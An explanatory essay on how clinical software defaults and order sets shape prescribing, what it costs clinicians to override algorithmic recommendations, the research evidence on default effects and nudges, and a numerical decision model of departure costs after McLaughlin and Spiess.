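# Institutional defaults and the cost of deviating from algorithmic clinical recommendations

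## How a recommendation becomes the default, and what it costs to depart from it

Clinical software usually has medical advice built into it. A hospital, clinic or insurer chooses a preferred drug, dose, test or length of stay, which then appears on the clinician's screen as the default, the course that will follow unless someone changes it. Any other clinical choice is a departure, and an override is a departure that the software records, usually because the clinician has dismissed or rejected a recommendation. Departing may take time, a written explanation or somebody's permission, and it may bring scrutiny afterwards. The departure cost consists of those burdens that fall on clinicians who depart but not on those who comply. The advice may come from a committee's fixed rule or from a machine-learning model trained on earlier patients' records. Much of the strongest evidence concerns fixed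 rules.

### From screen to patient

At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, a surgeon who sends a teenager home after a tonsillectomy opens a discharge order set, a group of orders that can be placed together, some of them already ticked or filled in. One of these is for an opioid painkiller, with the number of doses already filled in. Until October 2020 that number was 30. A research team then reset it to 12, based on patients' own reports of how much they had taken, and deliberately didn't announce the change. The prescription is now for 12 doses unless the surgeon notices the number, clicks on it and types another.

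A year later, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 of the service's senior surgeons and trainees for *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*. None had noticed the change, although ten had written at least one prescription for exactly 12 doses. The interviewees also described other constraints on opioid prescriptions. One trainee believed that the record blocks any prescription for more than three to five days' supply until the prescriber checks the state's database of controlled-drug prescriptions. Another said that adults often need opioids for seven to ten days but that insurance allows only five days' supply at a time, sometimes three. This trainee therefore prescribes five days' supply and tells the patient that this is the maximum.

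Clinicians enter such a prescription through computerized order entry, the part of the electronic health record that sends orders for drugs, tests and nursing tasks to whoever carries them out. Clinical decision support adds recommendations, warnings or predictions about the particular patient. AHRQ's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists the typical functions as suggested doses, routes and frequencies, along with checks for allergies and drug interactions. A clinical pathway is broader than an order set. It is an institution's or insurer's preferred sequence of care for a condition, such as which drug to try first and which test to do next.

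Hospitals use these tools on a large scale. Naicker, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns and Perceptions of Standard Order Set Use Among Physicians*, counted 335,066 uses of order sets in five public hospitals in Queensland, Australia, between January and May 2021. Doctors there could typically choose whether to open an order set, although a hospital can require them to use a particular one.

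None of this requires machine learning, and the Michigan default was just a number in a box. Newer products generate a suggestion for each patient. Epic, the largest US vendor of health records, released a tool in 2026 that listens to the appointment, drafts the note and can suggest orders from the conversation. According to Healthcare Dive, clinicians must review the suggested orders before placing them, and Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes orders waiting in a queue for the clinician to verify, edit and sign. Both the old order set and the new queue require a signature, but the orders are already filled in, so ordering anything else takes more work than signing what is there.

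### Who sets the default

The most straightforward way to make a recommendation the default is to pre-select it. Whoever configures the screen makes that choice, which may mean the vendor, the hospital's informatics staff or, as in Michigan, a research team working with one surgical service. Leaving an option off the screen can have much the same effect. In Bristol, England, staff removed starch, an intravenous fluid, from a prescribing template in April 2009, though doctors could still order it elsewhere in the same system. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013), in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*, reported that the mean volume per patient fell from 480 ml to 21 ml. They had no comparison group, and the clinicians already intended to use less starch, so the whole decrease cannot be attributed to the template. The template may have helped them act on that intention.

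Committees approve most order sets before a clinician sees them. Under the US federal rule on hospital records (eCFR, *Condition of participation*, 2021), a hospital may use order sets and protocols only if its medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leadership have reviewed and approved them. The contents must agree with nationally recognized, evidence-based guidelines, the same groups must review them regularly, and a responsible practitioner must sign each use. The American Medical Association (2026) still lists the same requirements. Hospitals must meet such conditions to receive Medicare or Medicaid payment, according to the instructions that CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, gives its inspectors. The rule's paragraph on order sets does not specify how easily a doctor must be able to change an item. In Queensland, too, clinicians lead the writing of order sets, and clinical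 networks and the hospitals' own governance bodies approve them.

An outside body, such as a government department or an accreditor, can set a performance measure, which defines the care that eligible patients should get and counts how many get it. This gives the hospital's managers a reason to preselect that care in the order set and to follow up with clinicians who leave it out, though the managers decide how hard to press them. A government can also require the protocol itself instead of measuring how many patients get the care. For example, the Queensland government requires a newborn examination before an infant goes home, and an electronic version of it was one of the five most-used order sets that Naicker and colleagues found.

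Insurers can also make a recommendation the default through payment. Under prior authorization, a clinician must get the insurer's approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment, and the insurer writes the criteria for approval. The clinician can still recommend something else, but care that meets the criteria takes the least further work, and it may be the only care available to a patient who cannot pay privately. Software increasingly checks whether patients meet the criteria. Epic, for example, advertises an AI function that compares a patient's chart with a health plan's criteria for medical necessity and shows staff which ones the patient meets.

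### The costs of departing, from cheap to dear

Departure costs run roughly in this order.

1. Clicks and time. Typing a new number takes seconds, but some designs make departing much slower. A doctor in Queensland explained that an order cancelled within an order set cannot go back into the same set, so the doctor has to start a new one and enter the order again while the patient waits for the medicine. Friction that makes an option harder to choose goes by the name of sludge. Some of it is accidental and some deliberate: *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a 2025 review, counts making inappropriate tests more tedious to order among the things that help order sets work.

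2. A written reason. The clinician may choose freely but must enter a justification in the record, as some hospitals require for antibiotics. The writing is usually short. It also leaves a statement under the clinician's name that colleagues who accepted the default never had to make.

3. Another person's approval. Here the clinician's own effort is no longer enough, because a pharmacist, senior doctor or insurer has to agree, and that person may be busy or may refuse. The software can enforce this with a hard stop, a block that prevents the order from going ahead until someone meets a condition. A soft stop is a warning that the clinician can dismiss.

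4. Monitoring and discipline. Managers may track how often each clinician overrides, compare the rates on a dashboard and raise them at an appraisal. In the worst case the job is at risk. This cost arrives after the decision and may never arrive at all, so what matters is how likely the clinician thinks it is.

5. Legal blame. If a patient comes to harm after a departure, the record shows a recommendation and a named person who went against it. The 2025 review lists medical liability among the barriers to acting on alerts. The cost is rare and potentially ruinous, and complying does not give full protection against it, since a clinician may also have to answer for following bad advice.

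The order is only approximate, since getting a colleague's approval by telephone can take less time than filling in a long form. But the list has a fairly clear break in the middle. *Systematic review of clinician-directed nudges in healthcare contexts* (Buttenheim et al., 2021) defines a nudge as a change in how options appear that forbids none of them and does not significantly alter financial incentives. It counts both defaults and required free-text reasons as nudges. A refusal of payment or a threat of dismissal falls outside that definition, and we can learn little about either from evidence that a gentle default works well.

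Some of the work that clinical software creates falls on clinicians whether or not they agree with it. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) describes clinicians who receive a warning that a patient is at high risk and must then check the underlying data, acknowledge the warning and record whether they agree. This work adds to the cost of deviating only where disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. Modi reports that in some organizations clinicians feel they must explain more when they ignore the AI's guidance than when they follow it. Her article is a perspective, not a study, so it cannot show how common this is.

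The purpose of monitoring also matters. Healthcare Dive reports that Epic and its customers try to catch the software's errors by counting the changes clinicians make to AI-drafted notes. A manager could use very similar figures to question the clinician.

### Why people follow the default

A signed order for 12 doses looks the same in the hospital's data whether the recommendation changed the surgeon's mind or the surgeon already thought 12 was right. Such prior agreement can be very common. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared people's first answers with software's advice in a non-medical experiment. The first answers already matched the advice on 89.38% of trials where it was correct and 25.58% of trials where it was wrong. Anyone who recorded only the final answers would have credited the advice with many answers that people had already reached on their own.

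A surgeon may instead trust the number too much. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can occur even when disagreeing carries no penalty. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. These readers had no insurer to persuade and no manager counting their overrides. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, not the error rate at any hospital.

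The third possibility is that the surgeon has doubts but follows the recommendation because departing from it takes time or carries risk. Modi describes how following the recommendation can seem safer than using one's own judgment when a departure means extra documentation or review. This looks like trust from the outside, but it calls for a different remedy. Teaching clinicians to be more sceptical of software will not help those who are already sceptical but don't have the time to act on their doubts or can't take the risk.

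Trainees in the Michigan interviews expressed both motives. One expressed trust: "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." Another, describing the rush between operations, was talking mostly about effort: "We're not gonna override things." Since nobody had noticed the new number, some prescriptions were probably written without any judgment of it. In *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, an interview study at two hospital sites, staff described doctors inadvertently accepting a proposed standard dose when the patient was on a different one. One physician guessed that 30 to 40% of the pharmacists' review messages were about doses that differed from the standard.

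Asking people how much they trust the advice does not show why they follow it either. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot that used short written cases and mostly nurse participants, found that participants gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them. It offers saved effort as one possible explanation. A better test is to record the clinician's own judgment before the advice appears, or to keep the advice the same and change only the burden of refusing it, so that any change in behaviour can be attributed to that burden.

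### Why institutions impose these costs, and why clinicians object

Institutions have good reasons to standardise. Two patients with the same condition may get different care only because they saw different doctors, which health services call unwarranted variation. *Improving Evidenced-based Outpatient Order Set Utilization in the Gastrointestinal Division*, a report from a children's health system, links divergent practice to medication errors and safety events. Busy people also forget things. The AHRQ primer separates errors of commission, such as an excessive dose, from errors of omission, such as failing to order protection against blood clots after a joint replacement. A ticked box is an easy remedy for the second kind. Doctors also cannot all review the literature before every order. A Michigan trainee said that in an ideal world residents would look up all the evidence for each type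 of surgery, "but we don't do that", and was glad that someone in the department had.

A default alone helps when a doctor forgets the recommendation, but it does much less when a doctor actively prefers the older practice. In that case, an institution may want to make it harder to depart from the default. One of the Michigan attending surgeons said that many colleagues had trained when 50 or more doses after a tonsillectomy was normal. They can retype the default number in seconds. The 2025 review lists the ability to bypass an order set and the absence of hard stops among the reasons order sets fail to reduce low-value care.

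The evidence for the institution's case is favourable but not strong. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* found that changing defaults improved hospital care more consistently than other kinds of nudge, but it rated all but one of the studies it included at moderate or serious risk of bias. AHRQ concludes that order entry with decision support reliably prevents prescribing errors but may not reduce the overall rate of harm from drugs.

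Clinicians mostly do not object to defaults as such. Most of the Michigan surgeons supported the lower number, and many supported it more once they heard that it came from data on what patients had taken. Doctors in Queensland broadly agreed that order sets saved time and helped patients, and one senior clinician credited them with a lower risk of over-sedation and death, but doctors complained that the sets did not fit some patients. One spoke of "a culture of recipe shopping", with doctors applying prescriptions and investigations inappropriately. Making it harder to depart from a default worsens this problem, because it hinders doctors with a sound reason as well as those with a bad habit, and the software often cannot distinguish between them.

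Sometimes the default itself is open to dispute. A Queensland doctor described a drug whose dosing threshold was lower in the local health district's guideline than in the state's recommendation. The order set followed the local guideline unless the doctor overrode it, and the doctor worried that colleagues who did not check the maximum dose would give patients too little.

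## What research on defaults has found

Most research on defaults is about choices people make for themselves, such as how much to contribute to a pension, which product to buy or whether to be an organ donor. The usual study compares two groups with the same options. One group gets a particular option unless they refuse it (opt-out), while the other gets it only if they ask for it (opt-in). The default effect is the difference between the groups in how many people end up with that option, or how much of it they choose.

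### Three explanations, and how to tell them apart

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people stay with a default. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls them ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease means keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. Endorsement means people read the default as advice from whoever designed the choice. Endowment means people treat the default as something they already have and judge the alternatives against it. A loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good, so people give more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain.

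Effort, endorsement and reference points all raise the share of people who keep the default, so an experiment has to change one and leave the others alone. To test effort, researchers would change only the work of opting out, say from one click to a long form. To test endorsement, they would change who set the default, or tell people that nobody in particular had set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the designer. To test reference points, researchers would call an option the status quo without making it any easier to choose. Another study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite did this with a policy option, and the label alone made the option more attractive.

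One could test for endorsement among the Michigan surgeons, whose default was 12 doses, by telling some of them where the number came from and seeing whether they then changed it less often.

### A pension plan

The classic field study followed a large US company in health care and insurance. On 1 April 1998, the company began enrolling new employees automatically in its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. Those who did nothing paid 3% of their salary into a money market fund, though they could leave or change the rate at any time. People hired in the year before the change had to sign up themselves, by form or telephone, and choose a rate and a fund.

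Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees who had to sign up for their company's retirement plan with employees who were enrolled automatically. Among those who had worked there for 3 to 15 months, participation was 37% in the first group and 86% in the second. The company had not assigned employees to the groups at random, but the groups were fairly similar. The company had also let employees join the plan sooner, but that change by itself seems to have made almost no difference.

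Automatic enrolment also narrowed the differences in participation between pay bands. Rates had ranged from 13% to 68% across the bands, and afterwards they ranged from 80% to 95%. A hospital that wants to reduce unwarranted variation between doctors hopes for a similar effect.

Automatically enrolled participants contributed less on average, however, at 4.4% of salary compared with 7.4% in the earlier group. Of these participants, 76% were contributing exactly 3%, a rate that only 11% of participants in the earlier group had chosen at the same stage. Much of the fall in the average came from people who would otherwise have saved nothing and were now saving a little. But Madrian and Shea calculated that about 12% of all employees in the new group were at 3% for another reason. Without the default, these employees would probably have joined anyway and chosen a different rate, in many cases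 a higher one.

How long this lasts is less certain. Madrian and Shea cite anecdotal reports from two other companies. At one, 65% of enrollees were still at the default rate after about a year, and at the other, 80% of employees were after two years. The published version of their paper, which Econlib quotes, mentions simulations in which automatic enrolment might lower total plan savings within a few years.

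Madrian and Shea attribute the result partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as the company's investment advice. Their comparison cannot show how much each contributed, because automatic enrolment changed both what happened to people who did nothing and what the company appeared to recommend.

### Organ donation, on the register and in the hospital

Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 article on organ donation is probably the best-known work on defaults. In their online experiment, people imagined that they had just moved to a new state and said whether they would be donors there. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 82% agreed when being a donor was the default and 42% when not being a donor was the default. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort can hardly explain the 40-point gap. When there was no default and people had to choose, 79% agreed, nearly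 as many as when being a donor was the default.

Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. Under opt-in laws, the share of people who counted as consenting ranged from about 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. Under opt-out laws, it ranged from 86% in Sweden to nearly 100% in Austria. They suggested the gap was wider than in their experiment partly because changing one's status in real life requires forms, telephone calls and letters. That is plausible, but the countries also differ in many other ways.

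In opt-out countries, these percentages are the share of people who have not registered an objection, which includes everyone who has never thought about the question. Collins complains in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* that even well-known researchers have misread these figures, and quotes the psychologist Dan Ariely describing them as the share of people "willing to donate their organs".

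Most registered consent also never leads to a transplant, because few people die in circumstances that allow donation. Even when someone does, the hospital needs staff to act on it, relatives may object, and doctors may hesitate to rely on a default. Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donations, adjusting for differences between countries, and estimated 16.4 donors per million people with an opt-out law and 14.1 without one. The donation rate was therefore about 16% higher under opt-out laws, while registered consent differed by nearly 60 percentage points. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed later evidence and concluded that donation and transplantation are higher under presumed consent, but that the law is one factor among many.

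Registration can still matter a great deal when the person chose it. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite New England data from 2010 to 2012 showing that, among medically suitable patients, the organ recovery rate was 32 to 44 percentage points higher for those who had registered. Families and doctors may give more weight to a choice the person actively made, though registered people and their families probably differed from the rest to begin with.

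In a hospital, a default can change nearly every order but have much less effect on what happens to patients, so a study that counts only orders may overstate the benefit.

### How large the effect is on average

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets that compared opt-out with opt-in, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice. Results varied widely, with 46 clearly positive, ten showing no clear effect and two clearly negative. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller effects on environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people may hold their consumer preferences less firmly.

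They also examined which of the three explanations mattered. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference, but effort may still matter, because the coders' ratings were rough and few of the studies deliberately varied how hard it was to leave the default. The shortage of such studies is the biggest gap in the literature on how the difficulty of departing from a default affects people's choices.

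There is a wider dispute about nudges in general, which include defaults, reminders, labels and rearranged menus. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effect sizes and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Publication bias can inflate such averages, because journals prefer statistically significant results and a small study reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large.

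Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of how studies go missing and gives more weight to those that predict the data best. The estimated average effect fell to 0.04. The title is accurate, but the full data supported "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally, so they don't establish that the average effect is zero. The analysis did find evidence against an average effect for nudges that give information or help people follow through on their intentions.

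The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of the choice, the group that includes defaults. The average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23, and the odds were about three to one in favour of a real effect.

*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also disputed the original reading. But effects can vary widely even when their average is near zero. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026), a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, points out that both corrections still imply a wide spread of true effects. The corrections also assume that this spread is symmetrical. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a symmetrical spread around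 zero would require many unpublished negative results. The data would look much the same if most nudges had very little effect, a few had large effects and hardly any backfired.

This is a fair criticism of the models. The post's alternative is an average effect of 0.26 to 0.44 among the nudges that truly work in the intended direction. That average is less useful to a hospital, because the positive effects in any spread have a positive average, and nobody knows in advance whether a new default will be among them.

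The most recent reanalysis, *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026), estimates that p-hacking, the practice of reworking an analysis until the result becomes significant, offset about half of the bias from selective publication in the nudge literature. This is probably because p-hacking made modest estimates significant enough to publish, when otherwise only very large ones would have appeared.

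Two syntheses from 2025 are much broader. Hu and colleagues pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses of nudges, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 psychology paper. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, by Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, covers financial incentives and training as well as nudges.

| Synthesis | What it pools | Average effect | After correction for missing studies |
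|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | 58 datasets on defaults | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Mertens and colleagues, corrected by Maier and colleagues | 447 effects of all kinds of nudge | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| The same, structural nudges only | Defaults and similar changes | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Hu and colleagues, as told in *Emotion Beyond Bias* | 14 meta-analyses of nudges | 0.27 | 0.29 or 0.004, depending on the method |
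| Kaiser and colleagues | 269 meta-analyses of behaviour change | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The first row is the only one about defaults alone and the only one where the correction clearly raised the estimate. Jachimowicz and colleagues used an older method, which suggested that studies with larger effects were missing. They warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much, so the 0.80 is not a reliable estimate of the true effect.

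DellaVigna and Linos collected 126 trials by two government "nudge units", teams that test such methods on public services. The trials covered more than 23 million people, and *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that the average improvement was 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 in comparable academic papers. Part of the gap comes from a single academic paper, which claimed that telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same raised the organic share from 25% to 76%. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, notes that the shoppers were not randomly assigned and that dropping this paper cuts the academic average to 6.4 points, which is still more than four times the government figure. The government trials typically tested simplified letters, reminders and similar messages, so they are better evidence of how far to trust published effects than of what a preselected option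 does.

Data Colada goes further in another post, arguing that the raw and corrected averages are both meaningless because the underlying studies measure such different things. The largest effect that Replication Index found in the Mertens data, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers finished the plate, so their scores were identical, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated the result. The effect on calories in the whole meal was about 0.80 standard deviations. A hospital cannot use an average that includes such a figure to predict what will happen when it changes a dose on a screen. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that preselecting an option often changes what people choose, sometimes by a lot, but the size of the effect has to be measured in each setting.

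### When leaving the default is expensive

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea of a nudge in *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as leaving every option open and being easy and cheap to avoid. Both later wrote about sludge, which a company uses when it enrols customers with one click but makes them telephone during office hours to cancel.

A default that starts as a nudge can stop being one if opting out becomes harder, even if the default option stays the same. Chile made its citizens organ donors unless they opted out, which they could at first do by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card. According to Jachimowicz and colleagues, the country later required a notarized statement. People could still legally refuse, and those who objected strongly would get the statement. But the extra effort gave people with mild objections a reason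 to stay on the register that was unrelated to organ donation.

This is why a default that is hard to leave falls outside the usual definition. If leaving is hard enough, even people who trust nobody's advice and feel no attachment to the status quo will stay. We can therefore infer very little about what people think from their staying when leaving requires a notary or a supervisor's permission. If leaving takes one click, we can at least infer that those who stay did not mind the default enough to click.

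The pooled estimates come mostly from defaults that people could leave fairly easily, so they could greatly understate the effect of a default that is hard to leave. The case for nudging also doesn't carry over to such a default, because it relies on people being able to choose otherwise easily. An institution that makes disagreement hard needs another justification, such as evidence that the recommended care is better for nearly everyone it covers.

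### What carries over to clinicians

*Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled 37 studies of prompts, defaults and similar nudges meant to get clinicians to talk with patients about what the patients want from treatment. The odds of such a conversation were about four times as high with a nudge. However, none of the randomized trials had a low risk of bias, and the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a large decrease to a very large increase.

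Doctors' training could weaken or strengthen the effect of a default. Most new employees have no considered view about the right pension contribution, but a doctor who has treated a condition for twenty years usually has one about the dose. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research showing that whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option, so a default should move experienced doctors less where they disagree with it. But the endorsement implied by a default is also more believable in a hospital, because a doctor has reason to think that a committee of colleagues read the evidence, whereas an employee may suspect that the company chose 3% for its own convenience.

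Repetition makes a bigger difference, because a saver who dislikes the default rate changes it only once, while a doctor who dislikes a default dose has to change it for every patient. Thirty seconds is negligible in a pension decision but adds up to several hours over a year of prescribing. With practice, overriding may become a habit for the doctor, but managers who track overrides will notice a habit much more easily than a single override.

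A pension saver who avoids filling in a form loses his own money, but when a doctor does so, the patient gets the less suitable treatment and may never know there was a choice. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked whether defaults work differently when the choice mainly benefits someone else and found no clear difference. However, the studies they reviewed mostly asked people for things like donations, and nobody in them was professionally responsible for another person's care. A sense of duty may lead clinicians to accept more trouble for a patient than they would for themselves, but it has to do so again for each patient, and the clinician does all the extra work of departing from the default while the patient gets most of the benefit.

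## A model of costly departure, with numbers

A standard model of treatment decisions shows how much the cost of departing from a recommendation can change what a doctor does, and when the change harms patients.

### Three thresholds for one patient

A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease can make two mistakes. Treating a healthy patient is a false positive, and leaving a sick patient untreated is a false negative. Call the harm from these mistakes c_FP and c_FN. If the probability of disease is p, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because it is a mistake only when the patient is healthy. Not treating has an expected cost of p × c_FN. These are equal when

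p = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

and the doctor should treat any patient whose probability is higher. Suppose that missing the disease is four times as bad as treating needlessly, so that c_FP = 1 and c_FN = 4. The threshold is then 1/5, or 0.20.

Now suppose the hospital installs software that recommends "treat" or "do not treat". A doctor who departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong faces an extra personal penalty, d, such as an audit, a reprimand or a lawsuit. Let d = 2, meaning the doctor minds the penalty half as much as the harm of a missed case. If the software recommends "treat", the doctor's loss from leaving a sick patient untreated is 4 + 2 = 6, and the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 6), or 0.14. If it recommends "do not treat", the loss from treating a healthy patient is 1 + 2 = 3, and the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 4), or 0.43.

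Suppose a doctor estimates that a patient has a 30% probability of disease. Without a recommendation, the expected cost is 0.7 for treating and 1.2 for not treating, so the doctor treats. If the recommendation is "treat", the expected cost of not treating rises to 1.8, which gives the doctor even more reason to treat. If the recommendation is "do not treat", the expected cost of treating rises to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 while that of not treating stays at 1.2, so the doctor does not treat. The doctor's estimate is 30% in all three cases and already includes anything learned from the recommendation. The patient's expected harm also stays the same, at 0.7 with treatment and 1.2 without.

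For any patient between 14% and 43%, this doctor does whatever the software recommends. That can mean too much treatment as well as too little. A patient at 17% would do slightly better untreated, but gets treated if the software recommends it.

### What McLaughlin and Spiess found

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this extra cost with two parties. A designer decides when the software will recommend each option, and a clinician sees the recommendation and chooses. Each has information the other lacks, because the clinician meets the patient and the software draws on a large set of past cases. They agree on how bad each mistake is for the patient. They differ only over d, which affects the clinician's choice but which the designer does not count as a harm. The model also assumes that the clinician knows how reliable the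 software is and interprets its advice correctly, which is generous for most hospitals.

In this model, a larger d makes clinicians follow the software more often and makes their decisions worse on average, because they stop acting on information that only they have. The effect is greatest in doubtful cases, where a clinician who might be wrong either way may choose mainly to agree with the software. A clinician who is certain of the diagnosis cannot make an error and so has nothing to fear. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings clinicians would do better with no advice at all. This could not happen without d, because clinicians would give poor advice little weight.

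We can calculate the harm in their simplest example. The clinician has a private score between 0 and 1, the software has another, and every value is equally likely. The patient is sick exactly when the two scores add up to at least 1. The table uses the error costs above and shows the expected harm per patient, excluding the clinician's personal cost.

| Advice | Harm with d = 0 | Harm with d = 2 |
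|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Treat" when the software's score is above 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.235 |
| The same, with the best cutoff for each d | 0.20 | 0.231 |
| "Treat", "do not treat" or "don't know", with the best cutoffs | 0.133 | 0.146 |

The advice halves the harm when the departure cost d is zero, and most of that benefit remains when d is moderate. If the software keeps its cutoff at 0.5, the clinician would do better without it only once d reaches about 11, nearly three times the harm of a missed case.

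The lower two rows correspond to McLaughlin and Spiess's design proposals. They recommend that software make a recommendation less often if it carries the larger penalty for overriding. In the case they emphasize, this is the cautious option, because a doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease is likely to face more trouble than one who orders an unnecessary test. They therefore advise making recommendations less conservative. When d is 2 for both recommendations, however, "do not treat" distorts decisions more, because 2 is large compared with the harm of needless treatment. The best cutoff therefore moves from 0.50 to 0.43, and the software recommends treatment more often. This removes only about a ninth of the harm that d added. The general result holds only for small values of d and under some technical conditions.

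Their other proposal is to withhold the recommendation when the software is least certain. In the example, the best design does this in about 37% of cases and reduces the harm to 0.146. Much of this improvement is unrelated to departure costs, since three possible messages carry more information than two. But adding "don't know" reduces the harm more when d = 2 (by 0.084) than when d = 0 (by 0.067), because a clinician who receives no recommendation cannot get into trouble for departing from one.

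Many products show a probability instead of a recommendation, and a doctor may read a high score as an instruction to test. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding scores in the uncertain middle range, although this discards information. Withholding also works less well if doctors start to interpret a missing score as a hint. They also conclude that if the doctor already has the full score, adding an explicit recommendation can only distort the decision.

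Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, also favour selective advice, but their reason is the time it takes to resolve a disagreement. Advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts what the expert already thought. They propose withholding advice when the expected improvement is not worth the time needed to resolve the contradiction.

### A cost after an error, or at every departure

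So far, the model has penalized the clinician only for departures that turned out badly. But filling in a form or telephoning an insurer takes the same effort whether the clinician was right or wrong. If every departure has a cost k, the threshold becomes (c_FP + k)/(c_FP + c_FN) after "do not treat" and (c_FP − k)/(c_FP + c_FN) after "treat", restricted to values between 0 and 1.

| Personal cost | Threshold after "treat" | Threshold after "do not treat" |
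|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 added to each wrong departure | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Each wrong departure feels 1.5 times as bad | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 for every departure | 0 | 0.50 |

Suppose the software recommends treatment and the doctor has proof that the patient is healthy. A penalty for errors has no effect here, however large, because leaving this patient untreated cannot be an error. If every departure instead costs the doctor 1.5 units, the doctor treats the patient unnecessarily, because that cost exceeds the 1 unit of harm to the patient. McLaughlin and Spiess think a cost on every departure is less realistic as psychology, but say it fits cases where the designer imposes a cost whatever the outcome.

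The row with the factor of 1.5 represents loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses. McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion can produce d without any audit or lawsuit if clinicians compare each result with what would have happened had they followed the software. The added cost is then proportional to the harm of the mistake. With this factor, the doctor treats the patient at 30% after either recommendation. Predicting what a doctor will do therefore requires knowing both how large the cost is and how it varies between the two mistakes.

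The chance that someone discovers the mistake also matters. An untreated patient who gets worse comes back to the hospital, whereas a patient who took an unnecessary drug and recovered may never attract attention. Clinicians are therefore likely to fear blame more when they depart from a "treat" recommendation than from a "do not treat" one.

### When a departure cost helps patients

In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, a departure cost never helps patients, because the clinician makes the best use of available information. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that it might help if clinicians weigh the two mistakes differently than the designer does. It might also help if clinicians have bad habits, like the surgeons who trained when prescribing 50 opioid doses after a tonsillectomy was normal.

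In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the software gives the wrong recommendation for 100. When clinicians can depart from recommendations without penalty or extra effort, they correct 60 of these errors and miss 40. They also depart from 50 of the 900 correct recommendations. That makes 40 + 50 = 90 errors, ten fewer than the 100 they would make by always complying.

The hospital then introduces a departure cost. If it deters 30 of the good departures and 40 of the bad ones, clinicians miss 70 wrong recommendations and wrongly depart 10 times, for a total of 80 errors. If it deters 30 good departures but only 25 bad ones, clinicians still miss 70 wrong recommendations but wrongly depart 25 times, for a total of 95. The software and the number of good departures deterred are the same in both cases.

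When all errors are equally harmful, a departure cost helps if it prevents more bad departures than good ones. Write G and B for the numbers of good and bad departures when departing is free, and g and b for the shares of them that the cost deters. The condition is

b × B > g × G

Here G is 60 and B is 50, so to reduce errors the cost must deter bad departures at more than 1.2 times the rate of good ones. Errors fell to 80 when the cost deterred 80% of bad departures and 50% of good ones, and rose to 95 when it deterred 50% of both.

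A cost that deters good and bad departures at the same rate can help only if B is larger than G. But in that case, patients would do better still if clinicians always followed the software. The argument for a moderate cost therefore holds only if it deters bad departures more readily than good ones.

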